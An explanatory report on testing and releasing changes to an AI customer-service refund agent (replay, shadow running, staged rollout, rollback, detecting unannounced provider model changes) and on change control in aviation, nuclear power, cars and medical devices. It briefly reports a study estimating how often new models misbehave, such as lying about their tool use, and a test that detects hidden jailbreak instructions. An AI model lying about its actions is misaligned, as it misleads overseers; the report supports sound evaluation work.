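Chronicle matches each tool call to a recorded result by the tool's name and the call's number in sequence, so the third call to order lookup gets the third recorded result. If only three calls were recorded and a new version makes a fourth, the replay stops with an error and the developer has to make a new recording.

The check misses a change in the order of calls if their number stays the same. Suppose the recorded agent looked up a lamp and then a chair, and the new one looks up the chair first. It receives the lamp's details and may then refund the wrong item, an error it wouldn't make with the real tool. The customer's messages are also recorded, so the new version can't get a photograph if it asks for one. Replay is therefore best for testing a repaired tool, where everything before the tool call can stay fixed, and much weaker for testing a new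 model.

*Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (Gretz, Halfon and colleagues at IBM and Red Hat, 2026) compares recorded agent sessions with replays of those sessions and fresh runs of the same tasks. The recordings covered 80 hardware-design and cybersecurity tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tools called at each turn overlapped with the recording by 0.87–0.90 in replays, but by only 0.20–0.30 in fresh runs. At the 95th percentile, a fresh run used up to 4.98 times as many input tokens as the recorded one, compared with at most 1.18 times for a replay.

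The replays stayed close to the recorded runs partly because they reused the recorded tool results and usually made the model call the recorded tool. This is useful for comparing two servers under the same load, but it removes the decisions that a test of the agent should examine.

Recordings also have to resemble the traffic they represent. When Gretz and colleagues replayed their own agents' sessions, the router sent most of them to a few servers and left the others almost idle. The sessions all began with the same long text, and the router favoured servers that had already processed it. The problem had not appeared with public recordings because their sessions did not begin with the same text.

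OpenAI avoids much of the difficulty by regenerating only one reply. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes a real conversation up to a user's message and has the new model replace the old model's reply. OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations to estimate how often new models would misbehave in each of 20 ways, such as lying about their use of tools. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5.

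In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report that replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a behaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7 of the 13. But across all 20 behaviours of GPT-5.4, replay was no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, and its worst estimate was 21 times too low. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay and the live system, which better engineering might remove.

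For coding agents, OpenAI had another model simulate the tools, because an unreleased agent with access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. The simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time and past tool results. When a third model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. However, a plausible tool result can still be wrong, and the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

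### Shadow running

In shadow running, the new version receives copies of live requests, but users see only the old version's answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with A/B testing, in which the new version serves some users, and advises most operators of safety-critical networks to use shadow running first.

Shadow running suits components that only classify. A safety filter's output has no effect until other software acts on it, so a new filter can classify all the traffic harmlessly. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a defence against attacks on language models in which a production version and a shadow version typically run at all times. Zhou recommends shadow running for high-risk medical uses, with staff working as before while the organisation records the model's outputs.

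The refund agent is harder to shadow because its tools have side effects. The shadow version can look up the lamp order, but if it also issued the refund, the customer would get the money twice. So the harness has to intercept refunds and emails and return an invented success message. From then on, the shadow session may no longer match what would have happened in production, since the real payment company might have rejected the card.

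Both versions also read the same database. If the production agent issues a refund first, the shadow agent sees the refund and correctly declines to issue another, which looks like a disagreement. The customer replies only to the production agent, so the two conversations diverge. The retailer can reduce these problems by giving the shadow agent a snapshot of the order data from the start of the conversation and comparing the versions only up to the point where they first differ.

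Between shadow running and release, a team can let the new version serve a few customers while an employee approves each refund before it goes out.

### Choosing the first share of traffic

A staged release starts with a small share of real customers and normally follows the cheaper tests. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) cites a recommended order of replay, sandbox, canary release, independent review and wider release, with criteria for rolling back. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests starting with 5–10% of traffic and monitoring delays, errors and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours.

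With those figures, the retailer would reliably detect only large faults. If it has 2,000 conversations a day and sends 5% of them to the new version for two days, the new version handles 200 conversations and the old version handles 3,800. Even if the retailer grades them all, it has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 96% to 90%, but only about a 20% chance of detecting a fall to 94%. A small first stage limits the damage from a serious fault, but the retailer needs the later, larger stages to detect smaller ones.

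The comparison group should be randomly chosen customers who get the old version on the same days. Last week's results are a poor substitute. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more while one model was in service than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this.

Comparing each version only with the one before it can also miss a slow decline. If the retailer accepts a loss of up to one percentage point per release, performance could fall ten points over ten releases that all pass. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes two comparisons. The new version must beat the current one on at least one main goal, and it must not fall too far below a fixed older reference on any ability the developer wants to protect. Lonkar gives proofs and a simulation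 but has not tried the method on a real agent.

### Why session-based routing concentrates harm

Suppose 1,000 customers each send 20 requests during the first stage, and the new version gets 5% of the traffic. If the router picks a version separately for each request, about 640 customers will get the new version at least once, most of them only once or twice. If it assigns each customer to one version, 50 customers will get the new one for all 20 requests. The new version answers about 1,000 requests in both cases, and if it fails one in ten, the monitor counts about 100 failures. But with fixed assignment, those failures all fall on the same 50 people, at two each on average. Anthropic's sticky misrouting in 2025 concentrated failures on some Claude users in the same way.

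It still makes sense to keep each conversation on one version, because a switch halfway through could change the meaning of a tool call that is waiting for approval and would make it unclear which version produced the result. The retailer can assign versions by conversation instead of by customer, and pick different customers for each release. It should look at the worst-affected customers as well as the average. If it does assign versions by customer, it has to treat each customer as a single unit when it calculates the margin of error, as with repeated runs of one task.

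### When to stop and go back

The retailer should write its stopping rules before the release and name the person who may stop it. Otherwise it is easy to explain away a bad result. It might use these:

| Signal | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Refund above €100 without approval, or data sent to a stranger | One case | Return to the old version at once |
| Share of conversations handled correctly | A sequential test finds the new version worse | Return to the old version |
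| Repeated tool calls | Twice the old version's rate | Stop widening and read the sessions |
| Delay or cost per conversation | A limit set beforehand | Stop widening |

Rules based on averages still miss faults that affect few requests, as Anthropic's canary releases did in 2025. A 48-hour window also misses slow effects. For example, a customer whose refund never arrives may not notice until the next card statement comes. The retailer could keep 5% of conversations on the old version for another month as a comparison group for late complaints.

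Going back to the old version is easier if it is still running. Each new version of the attack-detection system described above runs alongside its predecessor instead of replacing it.

### Monitoring after full release

Once the new version serves everyone, the retailer can still run a fixed set of conversations through the live system every day and grade the results, along with a random sample of real conversations. If the score on real conversations falls while the score on the fixed set holds steady, customers are probably asking for different things. If both fall, something in the system or the grading has probably changed. The fixed conversations must use the same route as customers' requests, or they will miss routing errors.

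Some checks don't require judging quality. Guo and colleagues at Alibaba can switch on monitors that look for repeated text and agents that keep making the same tool calls. These monitors catch odd behaviour in requests that finish without an error. OpenAI applies the same graders before and after a release, so it can check its predictions.

### Detecting changes that a provider has not announced

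The retailer can't stage a change that its model provider makes, and may not hear about it. Researchers have developed inexpensive tests that detect such changes from outside.

**Log-probability tracking.** Some services return the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens along with the text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token and record the logarithms of these probabilities. The numbers fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the test compares averages from two periods:

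S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here n is the number of different tokens that appeared, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the earlier and later periods. To check whether S is larger than chance would produce, the test shuffles the samples between the periods many times and recalculates S each time.

The researchers checked 189 services hourly over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models with public weights. They had asked several providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody knows how many of the 37 were false alarms.

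**Border inputs.** Most services don't return token probabilities. B3IT, the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), therefore uses border inputs, which are prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At temperature zero, the model sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other, and a tiny change to the model can make it always return the same one. B3IT finds these prompts by trying short random prompts three times each and keeping those with varying answers. It samples each of these 50 times as a reference, and later sends five of them three times each to check for changes.

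A single prompt would be unreliable. If two tokens are equally likely, three samples are identical a quarter of the time even when nothing has changed. Ten samples would cut this to 0.2%. B3IT instead averages over its five prompts, and in a field trial the researchers counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. They found eight such shifts in 23 days across 53 services. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger model.

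**The rank-based uniformity test.** Both of those methods compare a service with its own past, so they can't detect whether it was serving the wrong model from the start. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares the service with a copy of the original model on the tester's own computer. For each of 100 ordinary prompts, the tester gets one answer from the service and 100 from the local copy. The local model scores every answer by how unexpected its words are, and the tester records where the service's answer ranks among the 100 local ones. If the models are the same, the ranks, one for each prompt, spread evenly. If they cluster, the models probably differ.

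| | Log-probability tracking | B3IT | Rank-based uniformity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Token probabilities, which 23% of services returned | Text only; usable prompts found for 78% of services | Text, plus the model's public weights |
| Cost | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | 100 requests and 10,000 local answers per check |
| What it detected | Changes as small as one step of further training | The same, slightly less reliably | Hidden jailbreak instructions and many 4-bit copies, but few 8-bit ones |
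| Accuracy | 0.915 | About 0.90 | Detection rate of 86–90% for jailbreak instructions, 39–64% for 4-bit copies, 5–13% for 8-bit copies |

The dollar figures assume OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1. For the first two methods, accuracy is the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5. The rates of false alarms and missed changes depend on where the tester sets the threshold. The uniformity test has a fixed threshold that should give 5% false alarms, but it flagged an unchanged model on a different GPU in 6–9% of trials. Its detection rates are averages over services that substitute anything from none to all of their answers, so they understate its ability to detect a complete replacement.

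All three tests detect changes but don't show whether the system has got worse. A model with one more step of training may serve the retailer's customers equally well, and Together AI's larger model may have served its users better. The tests can also miss harmful changes. If a provider shortened answers at busy times, the first token might stay the same. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests has only about an 18% chance of affecting at least one of 24 hourly checks in a day.

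The retailer should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to run its own regression tests. It would spend a few dollars a year to learn when a full run of 500 conversations is worth paying for.

### Privacy and user reports

Real sessions contain names, addresses and complaints, so developers can't inspect them freely. Gretz and colleagues note that recording the full content of live traffic generally requires users' explicit consent. To check whether their recordings were representative, they used only the lengths of about 2.2 million live requests and answers. Chronicle removes secrets and personal data before it stores a session. This protects customers but may also remove whatever caused a failure, such as an unusual character in a name.

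Privacy rules also skew the evidence. OpenAI limited its study of ChatGPT to conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and all API traffic. The retailer reaches its model through an API, so OpenAI's estimates are weak evidence about agents like the retailer's.

Outside researchers have even less data because laboratories usually can't share private conversations with them, as OpenAI notes on its alignment blog. OpenAI tried its method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the results were still accurate enough to show roughly which problems are common.

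User reports avoid part of the privacy problem, since a customer who complains can agree to share the conversation. They can also reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, and users were the first to notice Claude's problems in both 2025 and 2026. The total number of complaints is hard to interpret, so the retailer should record the version with each report and compare complaints between versions. If the new version handles 5% of the traffic and 40 complaints arrive, about two should be about the new version if it is no worse than the old one. Seven would be a strong warning, because chance alone would produce at least that many less than 1% of the time.

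A lack of complaints is weak evidence that the system is working correctly. A customer refunded €390 instead of €39 may never report it, so the retailer also has to compare refunds with orders.

### What a rollback cannot undo

As Lonkar points out, a rollback restores the old configuration but can't reverse what the agent has already done outside it. The retailer can ask customers to return excess refunds, though many won't, and it can restore a deleted file if there is a backup. If the agent gave a customer's address to a stranger, the retailer can't undo the disclosure.

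Rolling back to the old version can also leave it working from faulty data that the new version stored. If the new agent wrote "customer has already received a refund" in the wrong records, the old agent will read those notes after the rollback and turn the customers away. Marking every note with the version that wrote it lets the retailer find and correct the false ones.

The retailer can delay actions that a rollback can't reverse. During the first stage, it could hold the new version's refunds for 24 hours before the payment company sends them, and move files to a temporary folder instead of deleting them. If it discovers a fault within that time, it can cancel the refunds and put the files back. Customers in the first group would wait a day longer for their money. The retailer can't usefully delay an email with personal data, because the customer expects an answer, so it has to rely on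 the email tool's recipient check.

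## Change control in aviation, nuclear power, cars and medical devices

Engineers who work on aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and medical devices regularly change systems whose failure could kill people. After each change, they work out what it could affect, test that, and write down why the older evidence still covers the rest.

| Field | What triggers new checks | Who decides | What record remains | Extent of retesting |
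|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | A change to approved software, its tools, its hardware or its use | The manufacturer, with more involvement by the regulator for major changes | A change impact analysis, summarised in the certification documents | Changed and affected parts |
| Nuclear power (US) | A change that affects a safety function or the analysis behind it | The plant, unless one of eight criteria calls for the regulator's approval | A written evaluation, kept until the licence ends if the facility changed | Depends on the change; the rule covers permission, not tests |
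| Cars | Any software update | The manufacturer, plus the approval authority if the update affects an approved system | A register of software versions and an assessment of each update | Affected functions, or the complete system |
| Medical devices (US) | A change that could affect safety or effectiveness | The manufacturer, under a plan the regulator has authorised or after a new application | Change records, test results and updated labelling | Affected parts; under a change control plan, the entire device where applicable |

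### Aviation: changed parts and affected parts

Most aircraft software follows DO-178C, a standard that the US organisation RTCA published in 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as one way to show that software meets its safety rules. Manufacturers may propose another way, but those that choose DO-178C must follow all applicable guidance in the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). European guidance, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, matches the FAA's guidance as far as practicable.

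FAA guidance calls for a change impact analysis before a manufacturer modifies software that regulators approved under an older version of the standard. The analysis determines how far the change extends, what it affects and which tests or reviews would show that the software still works as intended. The manufacturer then does those checks and summarises the analysis in its certification plan or its final summary of the work.

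A companion document, the FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017), lists what the analysis covers. It starts from the released baseline and goes well beyond the code. Each item has a rough counterpart in an AI product:

| Item in the FAA's list | Comparable change to an AI product |
|---|---|
| Software level (how serious a failure could be) | An agent that only answered questions may now pay refunds |
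| Development or verification environment | A new model grades the test answers |
| Tools | A new compiler translates the model's code for the chip |
| Processor or other hardware | The provider moves the model to another kind of chip |
| Configuration data, especially if it turns functions on or off | A lower default for reasoning effort |
| Interfaces, inputs and outputs | A new field in the results of order lookup |
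| Requirements, design and code | New wording in the system prompt |

Under DO-178C, if a different compiler produces different machine code, earlier test results may no longer be valid. If the processor changes, engineers repeat the tests of how the software and hardware work together. By the same logic, a good result for Claude on Nvidia's GPUs would not have been enough to approve it on Google's TPUs, where the top-k compiler bug appeared in 2025. DO-178C also covers reusing unchanged software in a new aircraft, the kind of reuse that contributed to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996.

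The analysis has to include parts that nobody edited. AIA (2022), the trade association of the US aerospace industry, recommends listing the direct changes first and then the "affected areas", which stay the same but may behave differently. A newer standard for whole aircraft systems, ARP4754B, makes this more formal. According to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, engineers put each element into one of four categories, and the category determines the work. If the retailer replaced its email tool, the result might be:

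| Category | Example in the refund agent | Work |
|---|---|---|
| New | The email tool | Component tests and complete conversations |
| Modified | The system prompt, which mentions the tool | Complete conversations |
| Affected | The model's choice between emailing and refunding | Complete conversations, including ones that need no email |
| Unmodified and unaffected | The code of order lookup | None, with a written reason |

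### Following a requirement to its tests

Aircraft engineers can tell which parts a change affects because DO-178C requires traceability, meaning links from each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Suppose an autopilot must disconnect when the pilot pushes hard on the controls. The engineers link this requirement to more detailed ones, then to a function in the code, its tests and their results. If somebody edits the function, the engineers can follow the links to find the tests that need repeating. They can also trace the links from code back to requirements to find code that serves no requirement.

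The retailer could do the same for its refund tool. It can link the €100 limit to a line of code and its tests. It can also link "refuse refunds after the deadline" to a sentence in the system prompt and a set of test conversations, but not to particular weights. When the model changes, every requirement that depends on its judgement may be affected. Traceability can therefore justify skipping tests of the order-lookup code, but it gives the retailer little reason to skip tests of the model's decisions.

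### More serious failures require more evidence

Aircraft manufacturers assign each piece of software a level according to the worst effect of its failure. DO-178C then sets the number of objectives that the developers have to meet and how thoroughly their tests must exercise the code:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition in a decision changes the result on its own |
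| B | Hazardous | 69 | Each decision comes out both true and false |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement runs |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | No requirement |

For example, an automatic brake might engage only if the aircraft is on the ground, its wheels are turning and the pilot has armed the system. These three conditions have eight possible combinations. Level A requires tests of at least four: one in which all three conditions hold, and three in which only one fails, a different one each time. These tests show that each condition by itself can change whether the brake engages. Engineers must redo more work after editing such code than after the same edit at Level D.

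Code coverage is much less useful for a language model. Almost any prompt runs most of the inference code, whether the model issues or refuses a refund, so full coverage provides almost no evidence about its decisions. An AI developer could still borrow the principle of matching testing effort to the severity of a possible failure, for example by testing more refund decisions than greetings.

A manufacturer can reuse approved software in a role with the same or a lower level. Before using it in a more critical role, the manufacturer has to bring the development evidence up to the higher standard, even if the software hasn't changed. By the same principle, if the retailer had tested a model for searching its refund policy, it would need new evidence before letting that model approve refunds.

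The severity of a change also affects how much the regulator gets involved. Under US rules, a change to an aircraft's approved design is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. A manufacturer can have a minor change approved by a method the FAA has accepted, without first submitting supporting data. For a major change, it has to submit data showing that the aircraft still meets the applicable requirements.

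ASA (2009), an association of aviation parts suppliers, published its edits to a draft FAA circular on classifying changes as major or minor. In the draft, the manufacturer classifies a change by analyzing it and assessing how severe its effects could be. The number of edited lines doesn't determine the class, so a small edit to a flight-control program could be major.

### Nuclear power: when a plant needs permission

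A US nuclear plant can make many changes without first asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Rule 10 CFR 50.59, *Changes, tests, and experiments* (eCFR), sets the limits. The plant compares each proposed change with its safety analysis report, which describes the equipment, the operating procedures and the calculations showing that the plant can withstand accidents.

1. **Screening.** Staff ask whether the proposal affects a safety-related design function, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that it works. If not, the proposal doesn't count as a change under the rule.
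2. **Licence conditions.** If the proposal would alter the technical specifications, the operating limits written into the licence, the plant needs the NRC's approval.
3. **Evaluation.** For other changes, staff answer eight questions. A single "yes" means that the plant needs a licence amendment before it goes ahead.

The eight questions are whether the change would:

1. make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent;
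2. make a malfunction of important safety equipment more than minimally more likely;
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse;
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse;
5. make a different type of accident possible;
6. make a malfunction with a different result possible;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds back radioactive material;
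8. depart from a calculation method that the report relies on.

Under the sixth question, a change can require approval even if it makes each part more reliable. Suppose a plant replaces two separate analogue pump controllers with two identical digital ones. The new controllers may fail less often, but a single software bug could stop both pumps at once. If the report covered only the loss of one pump, the plant needs approval. The retailer has a similar problem if its main model and its fallback run behind the same harness, because one fault in the harness could disable both.

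### What counts as a minimal increase

NEI 96-07, industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed, gives a numerical test for radiation doses. An increase is minimal if it uses up no more than a tenth of the margin to the regulatory limit. If the limit is 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) and the report's calculated dose for an accident is 5 rem, the margin is 20 rem, so a change could raise the dose by up to 2 rem without approval.

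The next change starts from the updated figure of 7 rem and could add 1.8. After ten such changes, the calculated dose would be about 18 rem, although no single change was more than minimal. The guidance also sets lower caps for particular accidents, which can stop the increase earlier. An AI developer who checks each version only against its predecessor runs the same risk of missing a large cumulative change.

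The eighth question concerns changes to the method of calculation. A plant may change part of an approved method if the new results are conservative or "essentially the same". In a comment on draft guidance that the NRC published, a reviewer suggested the example of moving a calculation from a mainframe to a workstation. The results always differ by less than 1%, within the margin of error for that type of calculation, so they count as essentially the same.

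That example resembles moving a model to another chip without changing its weights, but a 1% tolerance is too loose for a language model, because a much smaller difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens it outputs. The retailer would have to set its tolerance on the model's decisions and actions instead of its internal numbers.

### What the plant has to write down

The NRC's inspector guidance, *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), distinguishes whether a proposal needs a recorded evaluation from whether it needs approval in advance. A plant that proceeds without advance approval must therefore be able to show why it was allowed to.

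The written evaluation must explain why none of the eight criteria applied. The plant sends the NRC a brief description of its changes and a summary of each evaluation at least every 24 months. It keeps records of changes to the facility until the licence ends, and records of changes to procedures for five years.

Rule 50.59 doesn't specify which tests to repeat after a change. Separate quality-assurance rules require a nuclear plant to control design changes as carefully as the original design. A new pump can therefore need extensive testing even when installing it doesn't require approval.

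In July 2026, the NRC proposed giving plants more freedom under 50.59. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), a plant could use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is no more than minimal. It could also adopt some new calculation methods without NRC review if it had an acceptable programme for verifying and validating them and measuring their uncertainty. Both proposals would leave more decisions to the plant and rely more on the quality of its analysis.

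### Cars: when the complete system needs revalidation

Carmakers' methods for changing software derive partly from IEC 61508, a general international standard for electronic safety systems. The standard requires engineers to analyze the impact of a modification before making it, and the result determines which stage of development they have to return to. They may have to return to the hazard analysis for a new safety requirement, but only to the code and its tests for a coding error.

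IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the most demanding. The standard highly recommends retesting a changed software module at every level, and retesting other affected modules from level 2 upwards. At levels 3 and 4, it also highly recommends revalidating the complete system, but lists an alternative, regression validation, which is a more selective check that existing functions still work. Developers who omit a highly recommended technique are expected to record why and agree the reason with an assessor.

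ISO 26262 adapts this approach to road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often drivers encounter the situation and how well they could control it. The result is one of four levels, from A to D, with D the strictest.

Under ISO 26262, a change request describes the exact change, the reason for it and the configuration it applies to. An impact analysis then identifies the affected documents and components, the possible effect on safety and the necessary tests. Authorised people accept, reject or postpone the request, and the manufacturer records their decision and what followed.

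ISO 26262 also requires an analysis when an existing system is used in a different environment. If a carmaker puts an unchanged braking controller into a heavier van, the tests of the controller's electronics may still be valid, but the stopping-distance results are not.

### UN Regulation 156: software updates and type approval

In many countries, though not in the United States, a carmaker needs type approval from an authority before it can sell a new model. The approval covers a particular design, which a later software update could change in cars already sold. UN Regulation 156, which the United Nations' vehicle-regulation forum adopted in 2020, therefore requires manufacturers to have a system for managing updates. The authority inspects this system and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years.

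For every update, the manufacturer has to:

1. identify the cars that will receive it and confirm that it is compatible with their hardware and software;
2. identify other systems that interact with the updated one;
3. assess whether the update affects any type-approved system, including whether earlier test results no longer cover the car;
4. assess whether it adds, changes or disables functions;
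5. record the purpose of the update, the assessment and the checks of the new software.

If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority, which may accept the modified design, ask for another test report or require a new approval. An update to the radio's station list would normally need no further approval, but one that changes how strongly a lane-keeping system steers might need it, because steering systems have their own UN regulation and the earlier test results may no longer apply to the updated car.

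The regulation also gives approved software an identification number, which the manufacturer must update when a modification leads to an extended or new approval. An inspector can read the number from the car and look up the software versions in the manufacturer's register. OpenAI's system fingerprint isn't linked to test results in this way, but a provider could adapt the UN approach by publishing a second identifier that changes whenever earlier safety results no longer apply.

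Manufacturers must ensure that a car can return to its previous software version or enter a safe state if a wireless update fails to install. This requirement does not cover an update that installs correctly but contains a fault. To catch such faults, manufacturers still depend on impact analysis, tests and reports from cars on the road.

### Medical devices: maintaining the software

IEC 62304, an international standard for developing and maintaining medical software, sorts software into three classes: A if it can't contribute to an injury, B if the worst outcome is a non-serious injury, and C if the worst outcome is death or serious injury. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that a relevant standard isn't automatically a legal requirement everywhere.

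The manufacturer analyses how each requested change would affect the product, connected systems and existing safety measures. Somebody has to approve the request before work begins. The manufacturer then repeats any checks that the change has invalidated and tests for side effects. It keeps a record that links the reported problem, the request, the approval and the result.

The standard also covers software that the manufacturer did not develop under its own process, such as an operating system or a database. The maintenance plan must explain how the manufacturer will evaluate upgrades and patches to this software. If a medical product relies on a hosted language model, the provider's updates raise the same issue, but the manufacturer may not know when they happen.

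### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

In the United States, a manufacturer generally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Repeated applications are slow for AI software that the manufacturer expects to improve regularly. A law passed in December 2022 therefore allows the FDA to authorise certain future changes together with the device. The manufacturer describes these changes in a predetermined change control plan.

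FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts:

| Part | What the manufacturer writes | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A limited list of specific changes, their reasons and the performance expected afterwards | A vague permission to "improve" the device |
| Modification protocol | Data, retraining methods, tests, pass marks and update procedures for each change | Choosing the test after seeing the result |
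| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together | Several acceptable changes adding up to an unsafe device |

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, reissued in August 2025, keeps this three-part structure. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer with an authorised plan must follow that plan. A device that deviates from its plan would generally count as adulterated and misbranded under US law, and the FDA could seize it or go to court.

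A plan can cover retraining on new data, additional types of input, or better performance for a particular group of patients. It can also cover new hardware, operating systems and cloud infrastructure. The device must keep its intended use. The manufacturer must specify whether software or people will make each change, how often, and whether every device will get the same version.

The protocol includes, where applicable, tests of the entire device after each individual change and after all the planned changes together. If the software controls hardware, the tests have to include the effect on the hardware. The manufacturer compares the new version with both the original device and the latest modified version, which guards against a slow decline. It may use only a subset of the original tests if it describes and justifies the difference.

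A manufacturer that can't resolve a change's test failure must record the failure and leave the change out. It may repeat the tests if an investigation finds a cause unrelated to the plan. This is much stricter than rerunning a borderline test until it passes.

The FDA doesn't approve each change again when the manufacturer makes it. The manufacturer documents the work in its quality system, updates the labelling and tells users what they need to know. The plan should explain how the manufacturer will monitor the device in use, and the FDA suggests that manufacturers consider when they would return to a previous version.

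### One allowed change and one disallowed change

The FDA illustrates these rules with a hypothetical program that analyses photographs of skin lesions to help primary care staff diagnose them. The manufacturer has validated the program with one camera. Its authorised plan allows the program to run on other smartphones and tablets if their two-dimensional cameras meet a minimum specification.

The manufacturer then wants to add two smartphones:

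1. It checks that both cameras meet the specification in the plan.
2. It tests the program with images from both phones, using the method in the protocol.
3. It finds that performance is statistically equivalent to the original result.
4. It adds the phones to the labelling, informs users and documents the change.

The manufacturer needs no new application. The FDA has already reviewed the type of change and the test that the phones had to pass.

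Next, the manufacturer wants to use a modified model with a thermographic camera, which records heat instead of ordinary colour. The plan doesn't mention this technology, and the tests with photographs provide little evidence about heat images. The change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so the manufacturer has to submit a new application, even if its own tests go well.

To avoid a new application, a listed change must also follow the protocol in the manufacturer's plan. In another FDA example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, which its plan allows, but it has to use a different reference standard (the source of the correct answers) from the one in its protocol. The manufacturer therefore needs a new application.

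The retailer could write a similar plan for its refund agent. The plan might allow new versions of the inference engine with the same weights and numerical precision, provided that accuracy on 2,000 stored complaints stays within a two-point non-inferiority margin. The protocol would also require tests of tool calls and refusals, a comparison with the original agent, and a gradual release. An email tool that can send to any address would fall outside the plan, however well it performed.

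### How plans work in practice

One example is Fibresolve, an AI program that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease, without surgery. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease it detects) and specificity (the share without the disease it clears).

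The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, so the program could not score well by recognising patients from the training or tuning data. Even if the new version scored higher on average, they also had to show that it was not inferior to the previous one in subgroups of patients.

Few AI devices have such plans, although estimates differ. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found plans for 43 of 794 devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, as Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) counted 28 plans among the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%).

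A third count makes the figures harder to reconcile. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology AI devices with plans up to April 2026. The FDA cleared 22 of them in 2025. Those 22 and the 28 from 2024 make 50, more than the 43 that Dabek and colleagues found over three years.

The studies' different sources may explain part of the gap. Almarie and colleagues read the summaries of individual devices, and the radiology study found that, for nine of its 34 devices, these summaries did not match the FDA's public database. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but by any of these counts, most newly authorised AI devices have no plan.

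Dabek and colleagues call the low use of plans a missed opportunity and suspect that unidentified barriers are responsible. However, manufacturers can still update a device that has no plan, by making smaller changes under their quality systems and applying to the FDA for larger ones.

The public also learns little about some of the existing plans. In the study by Dabek and colleagues, 83% of the public documents described a modification protocol and 72% described an impact assessment. In the radiology study, public summaries scored an average of 5 out of 8 points for completeness. None of them described continuous monitoring of performance or thresholds for when a change in the data should trigger retraining. Manufacturers may have given the FDA these details confidentially, but a hospital can't use them to decide when to run its own checks.

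## Ariane 5, the CrowdStrike outage and the limits of the comparison

Change impact analysis works only if somebody notices what a change affects. Engineers missed an important effect of a change before the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 and before an update to CrowdStrike's security software in 2024. In both cases, the software that failed had passed its tests and already worked in practice.

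### Ariane 5: old software on a new rocket

On 4 June 1996, Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. Engineers had reused this system from Ariane 4 almost unchanged. The rocket carried two identical units, one active and one in reserve.

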